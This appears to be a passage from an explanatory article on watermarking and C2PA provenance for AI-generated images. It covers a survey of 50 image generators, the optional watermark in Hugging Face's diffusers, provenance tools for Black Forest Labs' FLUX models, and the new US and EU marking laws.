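The researchers made at least two pictures with each system on its standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, to see whether any system put a visible label on deepfakes in particular. When a system refused, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead.

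They then looked for marks in the pictures by reading the metadata, running C2PA's verification tool and trying two watermark detectors. One detector was Google's, and the other is part of invisible-watermark, an open-source library that Stability AI and the model developer Black Forest Labs use. They also searched each system's documentation and any public code. A system passed if they found either a mark or documentation that it used one.

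Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) used some kind of machine-readable mark. Five of those marked only some of their images, and without them the share would be 28%.

| Type of system | Tested | Marked | Marked some images | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own models | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Apps that use another company's model and mostly name it | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Widgets and Spaces on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
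| Apps that don't disclose their model | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

Companies running their own models did far better at marking images than anyone else. Many also own a social network, a search engine or another media platform, and Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that they may mark images mainly to keep AI content from polluting those platforms or their own training data. Apps that rent a model have less reason to mark the images they generate.

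Many of the marks were also weak. Twelve systems used metadata, but only five of those followed the C2PA standard. Six relied on unsigned metadata alone. Visible labels were less common. Four systems always added one, and five more added one that users could avoid, in some cases by paying.

None of the five Hugging Face widgets produced an image with a detectable mark. The widgets ran Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL, FLUX.1 [dev] from Black Forest Labs, and a modified version of FLUX.1 [dev]. One of the five Hugging Face Spaces added metadata, another watermarked some of its images, and the other three produced images with no mark. None of the ten widgets and Spaces used C2PA.

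One of the unmarked Spaces was Black Forest Labs' own demo of FLUX.1 [dev], although the company's public code for its FLUX models uses the invisible-watermark library. Another was DreamO, which the Chinese company ByteDance built on the same model.

The widget results are the most striking because Hugging Face could have marked each picture on the server before the visitor received it, whatever the model's developer had done. It provides the interface and infrastructure for the widgets and turns them on by default for public models, so it was in much the same position as Truepic had been with its Spaces.

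Ten systems are too few to estimate how many of the Hub's image generators mark their output. The survey could also have missed some marks. The researchers cite Truepic's watermarking Space and Imatag's commercial service as options for developers, but they had no detector for Imatag's watermark or for the Steg.AI watermark in Truepic's Space. They would have counted a picture from Imatag's decoder as unmarked. That probably didn't affect the results for the widgets, since none of them ran SDXL Turbo. A few systems had no download button, and the researchers warn that saving those images in other ways may have lost some metadata.

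### The watermark in diffusers

Eight systems in the survey had an invisible watermark. Google and Stability AI disclosed theirs, but the other six providers did not. Those six watermarks all came from the invisible-watermark library. The providers may not have known about them, since a developer can add this watermark unknowingly by running someone else's code.

By default, Hugging Face's diffusers library watermarks images only if the user has also installed the invisible-watermark package. Developers can also turn the watermark on or off with the "add_watermarker" setting, according to *Stable Diffusion XL*, Hugging Face's documentation page for that model. Someone who installs only diffusers and doesn't change the setting will get unmarked images without having chosen to.

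Hugging Face was stricter at first. When Stable Diffusion XL came out in the summer of 2023, Hugging Face's diffusers library required the watermarking package to run the model, and one user got an error message until they installed it. Other users soon noticed that they could see the watermark, which was meant to be invisible.

The clearest evidence is in a bug report, *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, which compares two pictures of a burger and fries generated from the same random seed, one with the watermark and one without. The pictures should have differed only in the mark, but the watermarked one had stray pixels that were easy to see when zoomed in.

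In July 2023, yekta complained in *Visible red dots all over the image* that the dots were visible at normal viewing distance, even in the sample pictures in Hugging Face's documentation. At first, yekta took them for a serious error. After learning that they were a watermark, yekta considered its purpose "meaningful" and objected only to how badly it worked. Others replied with ways to disable it, including one that required changing a single line of code.

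Some users had a reason to avoid even an invisible watermark. The person who had been unable to run the model without the package was a master's student making synthetic pictures to train an image classifier. If every synthetic picture contained the same hidden pattern, the classifier might learn the pattern along with the objects.

Within days of yekta's complaint, Hugging Face released an update that made the watermark optional so the model would be more usable. Patrick von Platen, the developer who made the change, also suggested replacing the watermark with Tree-Ring, the University of Maryland method that hides a pattern in the starting noise. The documentation still names the original library, so this does not seem to have happened.

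Hugging Face understandably gave way, since few people will keep a watermark that spoils their pictures when they can delete it in a minute, and a mandatory one might have pushed them towards other software. But the update also removed the watermark for people who didn't object to it and had just never installed the package. Hugging Face could have kept it on by default and let users turn it off.

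Another user in the burger thread tested whether pictures from Hugging Face's hosted version of the model carried the watermark. Nearly all the pictures the user made with diffusers on their own computer had all 48 bits correct. Pictures from the hosted service had only about 21 correct, slightly fewer than the 24 expected by chance.

The likely explanations are that the server didn't have the watermarking package or that it compressed the pictures before sending them. The same user had found that JPEG compression could cut the share of correct bits from 85% to 56%. In Imatag's benchmark, this type of watermark also did badly after moderate edits. The same two explanations could also account for the Maastricht survey's failure to find a watermark from the Stable Diffusion XL widget, and under either one, the person who received the picture had no working watermark to check.

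### What FLUX models include

By the time of the survey, Black Forest Labs had joined Stability AI as a main supplier of open image models. Almost all the apps that named their model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs.

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in November 2025. According to the model card, which is also copied on Unsloth's *FLUX.2-dev* page, the company's code for running the model includes "an example of pixel-layer watermarking", and the repository links to the C2PA provenance standard. Black Forest Labs (2026) explained that it included such links to help other developers.

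The watermarking example is in the company's own code, but according to the card, users can also run the model with diffusers or ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images on a home computer. The card's sample code for diffusers has no watermarking step, so a user who copies it may never see the example.

Black Forest Labs' licence requires anyone who runs FLUX.2 [dev] to use filters or manual review to catch harmful content, and the company warns that it may contact known operators at random to check. The model card has no similar requirement for watermarks or signed records.

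Such a requirement would be hard to enforce. To download *FLUX.2-dev* from Black Forest Labs' official page, people have to accept the licence and agree to share their contact information. Unsloth, which publishes versions of open models and tools for using them, reposted the same weights on the Hub, where people could download them without these steps. The licence still applies to the copy, but Black Forest Labs doesn't learn who downloads it.

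A watermark built into the weights would have carried over to the copy. The model card doesn't describe one, though the model's structure would suit Imatag's approach. Like Stable Diffusion, FLUX.2 [dev] has an autoencoder, which the official file list shows as a separate 336 MB file alongside the 64.4 GB main file. A developer could add a watermark to the autoencoder before release without changing the main file.

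The developer of a new model can also publish only the marked decoder. Users would then have no unmarked original to fall back on, unlike users of SDXL Turbo. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that if the few most popular models came with robust watermarks, developers building apps on them would not need to remember to add a mark, and could avoid one only by deliberately removing it.

Black Forest Labs now provides customers of its own online service with nearly everything that Truepic demonstrated in 2023. According to its August 2026 help page, *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs*, the company signs every image from its API, which other companies' software uses to request pictures. The signed record includes the time and the model's name and version, but not the prompt or anything that could identify the customer. The company can also add an invisible watermark that helps recover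 a lost record, though it describes this step as optional.

None of this applies to people who download an open-weight FLUX model and run it themselves. Black Forest Labs does not let others use its signing certificates, for the same good reason that Truepic kept its keys secret. Anyone who wants signed images has to obtain a certificate and run their own signing system, which is reasonable for a company with engineers but a lot to ask of a hobbyist. What a viewer can find out about a FLUX picture therefore depends on whose computer made it, even when the model is the same.

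Making pictures at home has become easier. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open-weight model in October with 5.6 billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. A compact version takes under nine seconds to make a picture on a mid-range card from 2023. In the company's internal tests, the model scored higher than larger open models and some closed ones, so people who want an unsigned picture no longer have to accept much lower quality.

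Many of them will run it in ComfyUI, which supported the model from the day of its release. Starling Lab built its signing add-on for ComfyUI in 2025 because the program had no provenance feature of its own. ComfyUI does, by default, save the settings and steps used to make a picture inside the PNG file so that others can reproduce the result, as a user pointed out in the burger thread. Someone who opens an untouched file can therefore see that it came from an image model. But this metadata is unsigned and as easy to lose as any other.

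### Hugging Face's later tools and the law

Hugging Face kept adding marking tools after its 2024 guide. That October, it built SynthID Text, Google's watermark for AI-written text, into its software library for language models. It later let developers put visible watermarks on AI-generated content in Gradio, its software for building the interfaces of Spaces. Both tools are optional, and neither adds an invisible watermark to images. Hugging Face does not appear to have ever required marking for the image models it hosts, or promised to do so.

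From 1 January 2027, a California law, AB 853, will bar hosting platforms from knowingly offering image generators and other generative AI systems that lack the disclosures the state requires. The law covers websites that let people download a model's weights or code, which is the Hub's main purpose. Its effect on a model like FLUX.2 [dev] is less clear, because the same weights can produce marked or unmarked pictures depending on the software that runs them. The law's effect may also depend on what a site as large as the Hub can be said to offer "knowingly".

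The AI Act's marking duties began to apply in the European Union on 2 August 2026, after a code of practice was published on 10 June. Providers of generative AI systems must make their output detectable as AI-generated, as robustly as is technically feasible, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Open-source systems are not exempt. But Rijsbosch and colleagues, writing before the rules applied, read the duty as covering finished systems, such as an app or a website, and not the models inside them. On that reading, Black Forest Labs has to mark the images from its own service, while someone who builds an app on its downloaded weights has to mark the app's images. On its help page, the company likewise assigns any marking duties for self-hosted models to whoever runs them.

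Hugging Face's position is harder to settle because it supplies the widget that lets the public use a model but doesn't control the model itself. Rijsbosch and colleagues think it could count as the responsible provider in some cases. They would prefer the law to apply to model developers, who are fewer and better funded than the small apps that now bear most of the burden. One of their proposals is to treat a company that offers a ready-to-use API as the provider of a system. This would cover Black Forest Labs' paid service, but not a person who downloads the weights and makes pictures at home.

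Masnick (2026) says in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* that the EU rules have forced Anthropic to watermark its AI-generated text. Masnick also relays a warning from the human rights group WITNESS, which generally supports transparency rules, that badly designed marking could be used for surveillance. For example, a filmmaker who gave their name when installing C2PA software might be identifiable from footage they leaked anonymously.
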